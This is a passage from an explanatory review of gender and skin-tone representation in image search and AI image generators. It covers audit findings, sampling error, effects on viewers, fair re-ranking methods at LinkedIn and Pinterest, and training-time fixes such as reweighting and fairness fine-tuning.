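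A program that classifies faces by gender can distort the count even if it mislabels women and men at the same rate. The Pew team trained one on nearly 27,000 faces. It was right 95 per cent of the time on test pictures excluded from training, but 88 per cent on actual search results. If it mislabelled 12 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men, a page with 2 per cent women would appear to have about 13.5 per cent, because men mistaken for women would far outnumber women mistaken for men.

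Labelling errors could account for much of one of the Pew study's more surprising findings. Lam and colleagues reported that result pages were less segregated by sex than the jobs themselves. In 38 per cent of the jobs, at least 80 per cent of workers were one sex, but only 21 per cent of the result pages were that uneven. Women were 9 per cent of the plumbers pictured and 2 per cent of actual plumbers. Kay and colleagues, who used human labellers, had found signs that results were more segregated than the jobs. Labelling errors wouldn't explain the overall shortage of women in the Pew results, though, since errors of this kind move the count towards equal shares and would hide part of the shortage.

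### From search pages to generators

In early 2023, Luccioni and colleagues carried out one of the first large audits of image generators, covering DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. They requested portraits for 146 professions and had a program caption each picture. Of the captions that mentioned a gender, 20 per cent described women for DALL·E 2, compared with 38 and 33 per cent for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Women made up 47 per cent of the actual workforce in those professions.

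The second method avoided labels. The team generated 2,040 portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and a program sorted them into 24 groups by appearance. The program then recorded which group each profession picture most resembled. Forty per cent of all the profession pictures fell into the group that came mainly from prompts for white men. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, Black people held 22 per cent of the jobs, but only 4.5 per cent of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into groups associated with the word "Black". A picture of a Black person can fall into another group, so these percentages aren't headcounts. The method is better for ranking generators than for measuring how far their pictures differ from workforce shares.

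OpenAI had announced its diversity technique for DALL·E 2 some months before these tests. Luccioni and colleagues used the developer interface and could not tell whether the technique applied to their requests. Auditors of commercial generators still face this uncertainty.

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) compared DALL·E 2's images with image search results for "intelligent person" and with US labour figures for 43 occupations. DALL·E 2's share of women was within five percentage points of the official share for eight occupations (19 per cent), and Stable Diffusion's was for seven (16 per cent). The Pew team had used the same margin for Google Images and also got 16 per cent. The jobs and years differ, but this rough comparison suggests that the generators came close to the workforce share about as often as the search engine did. However, women's share was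 on average about six points below the workforce figure in Google's images and 27 points below it in DALL·E 2's captions.

Newer generators don't all favour the same gender. Balestri tested the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. He gave each model four prompts that named no occupation ("a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", each followed by "photorealistic") and collected 400 pictures per prompt from each, 3,200 in total. A program classified 96.4 per cent of the people as white. Gemini's were 93.7 per cent women, while GPT's were 70.6 per cent men, so at most one model can match the gender split of pictures on the web. An auditor who pooled the two models would report 61.5 per cent women, which is a milder imbalance than either model has, and would miss that they favour opposite genders.

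The figure for race is less reliable than the one for gender. For the prompt "a person", skin tone in Gemini's images averaged about 5 on the Monk scale, near the middle, yet the classifier labelled nearly 96 per cent of the people white and none Black. Either the classifier misclassified some darker-skinned people, or warm light and make-up made light skin measure darker. Having human labellers check a sample would help to settle this.

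Several recent audits come from medicine, where detailed staff records provide a baseline. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025) compared generated doctors in 30 specialties with the workforce of the National Health Service in England. Men made up 82 per cent of the generated doctors and 47 per cent of the real ones, and neither of the two generators produced a female general practitioner. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* examined pictures of anaesthesia and intensive-care staff from four generators, including DALL·E 3 and Gemini. On average across the generators, 70.7 per cent of the people had light skin and 2.9 per cent had dark skin. Fewer than 3 per cent looked older than 60. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined over 750 pictures from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram and found that women looked younger than men and were more likely to smile. Guilbeault and colleagues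 found a similar age difference in images on the web.

*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025) shows how much a judgment of fairness depends on the target. It covers 100 images of each leadership position from each of three generators. The table gives the percentage of men.

| Post | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | US hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
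| Chief executive | 100 | 96 | 68 | 73.2 |
| Chief financial officer | 100 | 84 | 42 | 65.2 |
| Chief medical officer | 100 | 91 | 53 | 85.7 |
| Chief nursing officer | 46 | 7 | 38 | 9.4 |

Google's Imagen looks the most accurate for chief executives, but its figures for the other three posts are 23 to 33 percentage points away from those in real hospitals and fairly close to half. If the goal is equal shares of men and women, Imagen is preferable for every post except chief nursing officer, where DALL-E is closer. Anyone who wants images to match the workforce would prefer Midjourney for medical and nursing officers, and would count Imagen's many male nursing officers as an error. A study that tested only chief executives would have missed this difference, because Imagen does best by both standards for that post.

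*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 51,300 pictures and 27 generators, including some of the most recent, such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Most of its prompts specify a group and a sex, such as a female Nigerian lawyer, so they can be used to study how a generator portrays each group but not how often the group appears. A smaller set leaves out one of these details to find what the generator depicts by default.

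### How many pictures are enough

A generator's pictures vary from run to run, so a count of them estimates an underlying rate, as a poll does. If an auditor requests 20 pictures of CEOs and two show women, the estimated share of women is 10 per cent. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share observed and *n* is the number of pictures. In this example it is about 13 percentage points.

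If 2 of 20 generated pictures of CEOs show women, the simple formula gives a share of 10 per cent with a margin of error of 13 points. That range extends below zero, which is a sign that the formula works badly for so few pictures. A more suitable formula gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent, so the auditor can't tell whether the generator shows almost no female CEOs or roughly the same share as in the workforce. With 400 pictures, 40 of them showing women, the margin falls to about 3 points and the range narrows to between 7 and 13 per cent. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so using 20 times as many cuts it by a factor of only about 4.5.

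Many published audits use small samples. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) includes a preliminary test of GPT-image-1 with 20 pictures for each of five jobs, and gives margins of error of about 20 points. All 20 construction workers were men, but a model that drew women 14 per cent of the time would produce only men in about one of every 20 such sets. Pooling the jobs gives a more informative comparison, in which 68.5 per cent of GPT-image-1's people were men, against 84.5 per cent for open models on the same jobs. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 pictures for each of 30 professions, which leaves a margin of up to 14 points for any single profession.

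Generating more pictures per prompt reduces only the error that comes from chance. Balestri used 400 pictures per prompt, enough to measure each one quite precisely, and the results varied widely between prompts. GPT drew men 99 per cent of the time for "a human being", 92 per cent for "an individual", 64 per cent for "a person" and 27.5 per cent for "someone". The overall figure of 70.6 per cent is the average of these four, and without "someone" it would have been 85 per cent. An auditor limited to 400 pictures would usually learn more about the model in general from 20 wordings with 20 pictures each than from one wording with 400.

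A page of search results can be counted in full. If an auditor saves the first 100 pictures for "CEO" and 10 of them show women, the share on that page is 10 per cent, with no sampling error. Labels may still be wrong, and a conclusion about occupations in general still depends on which ones the auditor picked. Kay and colleagues counted every usable picture on each page, so the width of their interval reflects differences between occupations.

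An exact count of who appears on a results page holds only for that page at that moment. Results vary by time, place and user, so researchers have to repeat the search under different conditions. Guilbeault and colleagues ran the searches for their 2024 paper from new accounts in New York, then repeated them through connections in Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto and got the same general result. Gleason and colleagues ran theirs from Boston with no user profile, using queries their participants had typed in 2020, so some participants probably saw different pictures from the ones the researchers collected. Gleason and colleagues note that earlier work found only small effects of user profiles on ordinary Google searches, but nobody had established this for images.

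Results can vary a good deal by place and language. In a separate part of the Pew study, Lam and colleagues searched for 307 translated job titles across 18 countries. Women made up 84 per cent of the nurses in Japanese results and 80 per cent in British ones. In searches for "CEO", the first woman appeared on average at about position 16 and the first man at about position 2. The team didn't have comparable employment figures for all the countries, so it couldn't tell which results misrepresented the local workforce.

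### When text can leave gender out

Text can leave a character's gender unspecified, which is rarely possible in pictures of people. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers measured how often language models do this. They gave six models the opening of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as the river or the store, and had the models continue it. They used seven animals and four settings and collected 23,800 responses. The animal was neutral or had no gender in 57 per cent of responses, was male in 41 per cent and was female in 2 per cent.

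The models left most characters neutral, which could count as a success, but about 95 per cent of the characters with a gender were male. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suspects that developers use neutrality to avoid bias in ambiguous cases and have almost eliminated female animals as a result. This is a hypothesis, since the team saw only the outputs. The proportions varied by model. GPT-5.1 made 65 per cent of its animals male, while Olmo 3, an open model, made 12 per cent male and 85 per cent neutral.

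These results seem at odds with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found that at least 77 per cent of the CEOs their language models invented were women. CEOs are a standard test of gender bias, so developers have had more reason to examine them than to examine bears. An auditor who tests only the well-known cases may be measuring how thoroughly the developer prepared for them.

ChatGPT also reproduced the age pattern in text. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had its GPT-4o mini model write nearly 35,000 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names in the same occupations.

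### Whether the pictures change what people believe

The 7 per cent in Kay and colleagues' experiment is the weight of the page in a viewer's second estimate, not the size of a typical shift. The viewer's first estimate had a weight of about 80 per cent. Even replacing a page of eight men with a page of eight women would raise the average estimate by only seven percentage points. The viewers already had fairly accurate beliefs, and Kay and colleagues tested them immediately after they saw the page.

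Metaxa and colleagues showed people search result pages with different proportions of women and people of colour. According to Gleason and colleagues, the mix affected how interested viewers were in an occupation, how inclusive they thought it was and whether they expected to feel valued in it. The viewers' own race and gender also mattered. These results are more relevant to the argument that pictures should widen people's sense of what they could do than estimates of workforce shares are.

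In a larger experiment for their 2024 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues asked 423 Americans to search online and upload what they found. People in two of the groups searched for 22 occupations each, one group looking for pictures in Google Images and the other for written descriptions in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible), those who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 stronger than either of the other groups. The text and control groups did not detectably differ.

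The participants also took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure how readily they connected men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger connection than the control group, and still did three days later. It did not differ significantly from the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is.

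In 2025, Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment on age with 459 people. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated that its workers were 5.5 years younger than did those who uploaded a picture of a man. This figure overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose what to upload, and someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have picked a young woman. The control group saw no pictures of workers, but also gave ages about two years lower for occupations they believed were mostly female. The researchers estimated that searching for pictures widened this gap by a further 0.84 years, which is a better guide to the pictures' effect.

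Kay, Guilbeault and their colleagues measured small effects within a single session. They studied search, where people see a page of alternatives, so we can't tell from their results whether a generator's single picture would influence people more or less.

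## Reordering search results to change who is seen

A search engine can have plenty of pictures of female CEOs in its index and still show hardly any on the first page, because it sorts by relevance and those pictures score slightly lower. Re-ranking can move them up, but it usually makes the results less relevant. The methods differ in how much information they need about the people shown, and in whether a developer can set a target share and be fairly sure of reaching it.

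### Penalizing pictures that resemble earlier ones

The oldest of these methods had nothing to do with people. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to stop text searches from returning the same information many times over. Their rule, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), fills the list one place at a time. For each place, it gives every remaining item *i* this score:

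λ × rel(*i*) − (1 − λ) × max sim(*i*, *j*)

Here rel(*i*) is the item's relevance, and the last term is its similarity to the already chosen item *j* that it most resembles. The item with the highest score gets the place. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the system sorts by relevance alone, and at 0 by variety alone.

With λ at 0.5, a near-duplicate with relevance 0.9 and similarity 0.95 scores −0.025, while a less relevant but different item, with relevance 0.7 and similarity 0.3, scores 0.2 and ranks higher. Carbonell and Goldstein tried the method on five undergraduates, four of whom chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task. They suggested a low λ, such as 0.3, for a first look at a subject and a higher one, such as 0.7, for narrowing the search.

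MMR compares pictures only by how alike they are and uses no information about the people in them. It is a clumsy way to change who appears, because an empty landscape differs from a picture of a man at least as much as a picture of a woman does. Karako and Manggala (2018), in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*, ran into this problem at Shopify, an e-commerce company that also offers free stock photos. They retrieved the ten photos most similar to a starting photo, and all ten were relevant and showed men. When they used MMR to raise the share of women to half of the people shown, only six of the ten pictures were relevant.

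Their fair version of MMR changes what counts as similar. It starts with a sample of photos that people have tagged, in this case 291 of men and 458 of women. An image-recognition network turns each photo into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the system averages the lists for each group. It then compares two pictures by their distances from those averages:

sim(*i*, *j*) = −Σ |*d*(*i*, *g*) − *d*(*j*, *g*)|

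The sum runs over the groups, and *d*(*i*, *g*) is the distance between picture *i* and the average for group *g*. Two pictures count as alike if they have similar distances to the average picture of a man and similar distances to the average picture of a woman. Once the system has chosen a typical picture of a man, it favours pictures whose distances to the two averages are different from that picture's. In the same test, this method returned nine relevant pictures out of ten, and half of the people were women. With only a tenth of the tagged photos, it returned seven relevant pictures out of ten, with the same gender balance.

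This method lets a company tag a few hundred pictures instead of its whole index. The evidence from this test is limited because it covers only one starting photo. An average picture of a woman also reflects the clothes and settings women tend to appear in, so the system may end up balancing those. The formula contains no target share, so Karako and Manggala had to try different values of λ to reach half.

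### Requiring a minimum number at every depth

A company that wants a group to have a particular share of the results can write that share into the ranking as a rule. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) did this for LinkedIn's Talent Search, which recruiters use to find job candidates. If group *g* has a target share *p*, the first *k* results must include at least *p* × *k* members of the group, rounded down, and should include no more than *p* × *k*, rounded up. The rule applies at every depth *k*, because otherwise a system could satisfy it for a page by putting all of the women at the bottom.

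For each place in the ranking, the system checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If one is, the best remaining candidate from that group gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the best remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose ten candidates have relevance scores falling from 1.00 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05, and the three with the lowest scores are women. Sorting by relevance puts the women in places 8, 9 and 10. The developer then requires at least 40 per cent women among the top one, two, three, four and five results. This gives minimums of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 women, which round down to 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. So the first woman must appear by place 3 and the second by place 5.

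| Place | Women required so far | Sorted by relevance | With the 40% rule | Weight of the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 1.00 | Man, 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 0.90 | Woman, 0.65 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 0.85 | Man, 0.90 | 0.431 |
| 5 | 2 | Man, 0.80 | Woman, 0.60 | 0.387 |

The weights allow for the fact that people pay less attention further down a list. Search researchers commonly give place *j* a weight of 1/log₂(*j* + 1), multiply each result's relevance by the weight of its place, and add up the products. This gives the discounted relevance of the list:

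- Sorted by relevance: (1.00 × 1.000) + (0.95 × 0.631) + (0.90 × 0.500) + (0.85 × 0.431) + (0.80 × 0.387) ≈ 2.72
- With the rule: (1.00 × 1.000) + (0.95 × 0.631) + (0.65 × 0.500) + (0.90 × 0.431) + (0.60 × 0.387) ≈ 2.54

The loss is only about 7 per cent, partly because the two most relevant candidates keep the two places that count most.

The third woman is in place 8. The rule requires a fourth woman at place 10, but there isn't one. Geyik and colleagues assume that each group has enough candidates, and suggest choosing from another group when one runs out.

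LinkedIn itself would have set a lower target, because it uses each gender's share of the candidates who match the recruiter's search, which in this example is 30 per cent for women. The women would then take places 4, 7 and 10. Because the rule rounds down, a lower-scoring group with a 5 per cent target might not appear until place 20.

The procedure can also fail to meet its targets when there are four or more groups. Suppose two groups have targets of 40 per cent each and two have 10 per cent each. If candidates from the two small groups score highest, two of them, one from each group, take the first two places. Both large groups then need a candidate at place 3, but only one can have it. Geyik and colleagues proved that this can't happen with three groups or fewer. For four or more, they proposed other variants, which reduced relevance significantly more in their simulations.

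### What happened at LinkedIn

Applying a minimum-count rule requires knowing every candidate's group. LinkedIn infers members' gender and counts how many of each gender match a search. It then re-ranks the candidates after each of two scoring rounds. Only the top candidates from the first round advance, so without the first re-ranking, too few women might be left for the second.

The company chose to intervene after scoring because the same component can then work with any scoring model. It can also run after other filters, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company. Geyik and colleagues describe it as a fail-safe that can be used alongside work on the training data.

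In 2018, LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the new ranking. The share of searches that met the minimum at every depth rose from 33 to 95 per cent, which mostly confirms that the rule worked as designed. More informatively, the number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted changed by no more than about 1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all recruiters worldwide.

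The paper also reports skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a group's actual share to its target share, which is zero when the two match. For whichever gender was worse off in a search, average skew in the top 100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011. The paper defines skew with natural logarithms, and on that definition the rise is from about 77 to 99 per cent of the target. But its worked example appears to use base-ten logarithms, which would put the starting point at 55 per cent.

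The message counts cover all candidates together. They show that recruiters didn't lose interest in the results, but not whether women received more messages or more jobs.

### Sharing out attention instead of places

In the ten-candidate example, women hold places 3 and 5, so they have 40 per cent of the first five places, exactly as the rule requires. But if the weights in the table stand for attention, the five places add up to 2.949 and the women's two add up to 0.500 + 0.387 = 0.887, which gives women about 30 per cent of the exposure.

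Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, argue that a ranking should divide exposure fairly, because ranking systems distribute attention. They imagine six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, so an average difference in relevance of 0.03 leaves the women with an average exposure of 0.39, 45 per cent less than the men's 0.71. (Singh and Joachims give the shortfall as 30 per cent, which is close to the difference between the groups' shares of total exposure, 64 and 36 per cent.) They add that such a small difference in relevance could arise if 3 per cent of employers were biased.

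No single order can divide attention evenly between two people, because one of them has to come first. Singh and Joachims therefore let the order vary between users. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that item *i* appears in place *j*, and *v*(*j*) is the attention that place *j* gets, then:

exposure(*i*) = Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

The system looks for the probabilities of placing each result in each position that give the highest expected discounted relevance, summed over all positions, while meeting a fairness condition. Expected relevance and the fairness condition are both linear in the probabilities, so linear programming, a standard technique, can solve the problem. The system then converts the probabilities into a small number of fixed rankings and draws one for each user. Someone who repeats a search can get the same ranking again if the draw depends on the user's identity.

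The developer still has to choose the condition. One option is to give each group the same average exposure, which lowers discounted relevance by only 0.4 per cent in the job example. But this condition doesn't depend on relevance, so if the women's scores were close to zero, roughly every second result would be nearly useless. The other main option is to make each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. This avoids that problem, but any bias in the relevance scores also affects exposure. Singh and Joachims also describe a version that controls expected clicks instead of exposure.

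The same list can give a group too much exposure under one of these conditions and too little under another. In the earlier example, women receive 20 per cent of the exposure over all ten places when the system sorts by relevance, and 26 per cent with the 40 per cent rule. That 26 per cent is more than the 23 per cent they would receive if exposure were proportional to relevance, but less than the 30 per cent they would receive if each person had equal exposure.

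Fairness of exposure needs more information than the other methods: each person's group, reliable relevance scores and an estimate of how much attention each position gets. That estimate is least reliable for images. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites research in which items that stood out visually drew more attention than their position predicted. The method is also slow, since ranking 100 results means solving for 10,000 probabilities, and Geyik and colleagues doubted that a live search engine could do it fast enough. Exposure is easier to use as a measure. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) measured it from outside the company, after inferring the gender and race of the people in LinkedIn's search results.

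The case for dividing exposure is also stronger for job candidates than for image search. A candidate near the top of a recruiter's list is more likely to get a job, while a model in a stock photo of a CEO gains little from a high position. For image search, Singh and Joachims argue instead that people may treat a page of CEO images as a sample of actual CEOs.

### Scoring a whole set at once

Determinantal point processes (DPPs) come from physics, where they describe particles that repel one another. As Kulesza (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, explains, they suit tasks in which someone wants a varied selection, such as picking sentences for a summary. They score a set of items as a whole. In the version that Pinterest uses, the score of a set *Y* is:

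2θ × Σ *u*(*i*) + log det(*S*)

The first term adds up the usefulness *u* of the items in the set. At Pinterest, *u* is the score the system originally used to rank them. *S* is a table of the similarity between every pair of items in the set, and its determinant, det(*S*), shrinks towards zero as the items become more alike. For two pictures with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². The developer sets θ to decide how much usefulness counts.

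This example uses the same ten candidates and assumes a similarity of 0.9 between two people of the same gender and 0.1 between two people of different genders. The man with a score of 1.00 takes first place. Adding the next man would make the determinant 0.19, with a logarithm of −1.66. Adding the highest-scoring woman would make it 0.99, with a logarithm of −0.01, which gives her an advantage of 1.65. The next man's relevance is 0.30 higher than hers, which gives him an advantage of 2θ × 0.30. The woman therefore takes second place if θ is below about 2.75, and the man takes it otherwise.

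Finding the best set would take far too long, so the system adds one item at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most. MMR compares each new item only with the most similar item already chosen, while a DPP considers every pair. Silva and colleagues cite research that found DPPs better at diversifying recommendations. A DPP needs each picture's group, or some other way to calculate similarity, but it has no setting for a target share. Low values of θ move the result towards an even mix, and high values keep it close to the original order.

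### How Pinterest diversifies by skin tone

Pinterest uses these methods in search, in Related Products (items for sale that resemble one the user has selected) and in the first feed a new user sees.

Pinterest diversifies results only for certain categories of request. In search and the new-user feed, these are fashion and beauty, and in Related Products they are fashion and weddings. The company chose these categories based on user feedback, user research and data on searches in which people had added a skin tone to their query. It did not diversify the regular home feed because established users may expect that feed to follow their interests.

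Pinterest uses a computer vision model to sort pictures of people into four skin-tone ranges in advance, and it stores each picture's range in its index. The range describes the picture, and Pinterest doesn't try to predict a user's ethnicity. It also doesn't use the ranges as inputs when it trains its ranking models.

The next step is to fetch candidates, which cuts billions of pictures to hundreds or thousands. Each part of the site does this differently:

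- **Search** uses an operator called Strong-OR, which works like an ordinary "or" but can also require that a minimum share of the candidates meet a condition, such as falling within a given skin-tone range. If too few pictures qualify, it takes as many as it can find.
- **Related Products** looks for the pictures closest to the selected item. Many machines search at once and pass their best finds upward, dropping the rest. Pinterest has them also keep the best finds from each skin-tone range in a separate bucket.
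- **The new-user feed** fetches up to twice as many candidates as it needs and then picks from each range in turn.

Pinterest first ordered the candidates with a method called round-robin. It splits the pictures into one list per skin tone range and takes the top picture from each list in turn, skipping any list that runs out. Pictures that show no skin or have low scores stay where they were. The method is fast, but it doesn't account for how much more relevant one picture is than another among those it reorders. Pinterest later replaced it with a DPP.

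Pinterest's main measure was the share of requests with all four ranges in the top *k*. Pinterest set *k* at 10 for search and Related Products and at 6 for the new-user feed. In Related Products, lowering *k* from 10 to 6 would have reduced the score by 45 per cent, and raising *k* to 15 would have increased the score by 28 per cent.

Silva and colleagues report a series of experiments, each lasting at least three weeks. The groups numbered a few million users in search and Related Products and hundreds of thousands in the new-user feed. The main results were:

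| Where | When | Change | Diversity measure | Use of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Oct 2020 | Round-robin | +250% | Engagement up |
| Search | Apr 2021 | DPP replaces round-robin | Minor change | Engagement and user growth up |
| Search | Aug 2022 | Minimum shares when fetching | +14% | Engagement up |
| Related Products | Sept–Nov 2020 | Round-robin | +270% | No clear change |
| Related Products | Mar–Apr 2022 | DPP replaces round-robin | Small fall | Clicks and saves up over 5%, share of users buying up 1.3% |
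| Related Products | Dec 2022–Mar 2023 | Buckets when fetching | About +1% | Not reported |
| New-user feed | Sept 2021 | Round-robin | +650% | No clear change |
| New-user feed | Mar 2022 | Fetching extra candidates | +63% | Not reported |

Pinterest didn't publish the starting levels, but the percentage increases limit how high they could have been. The measure can't exceed 100 per cent, so a score that rose by 250 per cent must have started below 29 per cent. Before the increase, therefore, at least seven in ten of the fashion and beauty searches measured lacked one or more skin-tone ranges in the top ten results. The new-user feed started at about 13 per cent at most.

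The results for Related Products also complicate the claim that diversification doesn't reduce engagement. Round-robin didn't measurably reduce engagement compared with no diversification, but engagement rose by more than 5 per cent when Pinterest switched to a method that gave some weight to relevance and produced slightly less diversity. A company that compares a cruder intervention only with no intervention can therefore miss the engagement it would gain from a better one.

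Pinterest and LinkedIn measure success with the same labels that their systems use to reorder results. If a model labeled a picture or profile with the wrong skin tone or gender, the system would promote the wrong item and the company's measure would count it as a success. Detecting such errors would take a separate set of labels, preferably made by people.

### The experiment with 600,000 users

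*Designing Inclusive Platforms* tested the effect on users in more detail. It covers Related Pins, the most heavily used part of Pinterest, where people see more pictures after clicking on one. For about four weeks from late March 2023, Pinterest randomly assigned users in the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand to the old system or to one that used a DPP for fashion pictures. The analysis covers 638,683 of these users.

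The change on the screen was modest. A user who had seen 16 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 4 of darker-skinned people would now typically see 14 and 6. The share of requests with all four skin-tone ranges in the top 20 tripled.

Users saved about as many pictures in total as before. The estimate was a rise of 0.5 per cent, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −3 to +4 per cent. This rules out a large fall, but not a fall of 2 or 3 per cent, which would matter to a company of Pinterest's size.

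Saves of pictures showing darker skin rose by about 15 per cent. Some increase was to be expected, because these pictures' share of all pictures shown rose by about 33 per cent. Together, the figures suggest that users saved a smaller proportion of them than before. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports the opposite when it calculates the proportion separately for each request, and also finds that users hid no more pictures than before. The two calculations weight heavy and light users differently, which may explain the conflict. The paper's results section says 70 per cent more users saved pictures from all four ranges, but its discussion says 53 per cent. The published coefficient supports the higher figure.

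The paper reports that total saves rose by about 11 per cent among users who, in the three months before the experiment, had been in the top fifth both for the variety of skin tones they saw and for how often they saved pictures of darker skin. Everyone else's saves fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that the old system had been hiding pictures that some users wanted, and it means that an average close to zero can hide a real benefit to a minority.

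Pinterest gave the new system to everyone in May 2023. Nine months later, a new sample of users was still saving a wider mix of pictures than people had before the launch, though the increase was smaller than during the experiment. There was no longer a control group, so other changes could have contributed to these results.

A second experiment, with about 838,000 users, added body type to skin tone. The share of requests showing all four of Pinterest's body-type categories tripled, while total saves changed by 0.1 per cent, plus or minus about 1.5 points. This is firmer evidence than the first experiment provided that diversifying results has little effect on overall use. Pinterest (2023) announced in September that it was using both labels in search results and related feeds for women's fashion and weddings.

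Kumar, Silva and Singh (2025), who ran the trial, were not independent of Pinterest. Their registry entry, *Inclusive Platform Design*, lists a Pinterest affiliation, and two of them had co-written the company's engineering paper. They registered the trial two years after it ended, so registration could not prevent them from choosing outcomes after seeing the data. Random assignment and a large sample still make the trial much better evidence than a comparison of the site before and after a change.

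### What re-ranking can't add

Every method in this section reorders pictures that an earlier stage found, so, as Silva and colleagues point out, diversity at each stage limits diversity at the next. If only 70 per cent of requests return candidates from all four skin-tone ranges, reordering cannot show all four for more than 70 per cent of requests. LinkedIn's double re-ranking and Pinterest's changes to fetching are both meant to raise that limit.

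Fetching a more diverse mix of candidates helps only if the ranking stage places them high enough for users to see. In Related Products, keeping separate buckets raised the diversity of the candidates by 8 per cent but the diversity of what users saw by only about 1 per cent. Silva and colleagues concluded that they needed to retune the ranking stage for the new candidates.

Reordering can only show pictures that are already in the index. To address this, Silva and colleagues propose sourcing more varied pictures, which means relying on photographers, retailers and users to supply them.

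## Changing what a generator produces

An image generator has no stock of pictures to reorder, unless it looks up reference pictures on the web, so a developer who wants different people in its output has to change how it makes pictures. Early changes, such as to the training data, alter the model's defaults, but each new target requires more training. Developers can make later changes, such as to the prompt, with little work and reverse them easily, but the old defaults return whenever those changes fail to apply.

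### Reweighting the training pictures

Before training DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. It preferred to remove too many rather than too few. The classifiers removed about 5 per cent of the collection, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

To test the filter's effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filter had removed more pictures of women, either because the web shows women in sexualized ways more often or because the classifiers were biased. The captions supported the suspicion that more pictures of women had been removed, as filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14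 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent.

That difference is fairly small. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48 per cent of their combined uses afterwards. So either the filter removed a much larger share of some kinds of pictures than of others, or the model amplified the shift. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures, so the example may also overstate the change.

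The remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filter had thinned out. OpenAI illustrates this with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real collection, nobody had to list the categories. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered collection, and gave each picture this weight:

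P(full | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier estimates an 80 per cent probability that a picture came from the full collection, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories instead of copying the filter's decisions. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 per cent of their original levels.

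OpenAI aimed only to undo the effect of its own filter, so even a perfect result would leave most of the CEOs male. The cost is modest for a company already training a model. Users can't see the change, because their prompts stay the same and they have no unweighted model to compare with.

### Fine-tuning towards a target

A developer can also train the model towards a mix that the data never had. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. During training, the model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The method then selects which faces to change so that the batch matches the target with the least total alteration. Roughly speaking, if eight of ten faces look male and the target is half, the method pushes the three least clearly male faces towards looking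 female and leaves the rest alone. Training also penalizes unrealistic faces and pictures that differ too much from what the original model would have made.

Shen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They measured the gap between the shares of men and women in each occupation, then averaged these gaps. The average fell from 0.67, equivalent to a split of about 84 to 16, to 0.23, or about 62 to 38. When they balanced race as well, the gender gap fell to 0.16. They generated only 60 pictures per occupation to measure gender, so even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance, and much of the remaining gap may be noise.

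The result for race depends on how the categories are drawn. The classifiers had trouble telling some of the original eight categories apart, so Shen and colleagues merged the eight into four, one of which combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. If each category gets an equal share, those three groups together get a quarter of the pictures.

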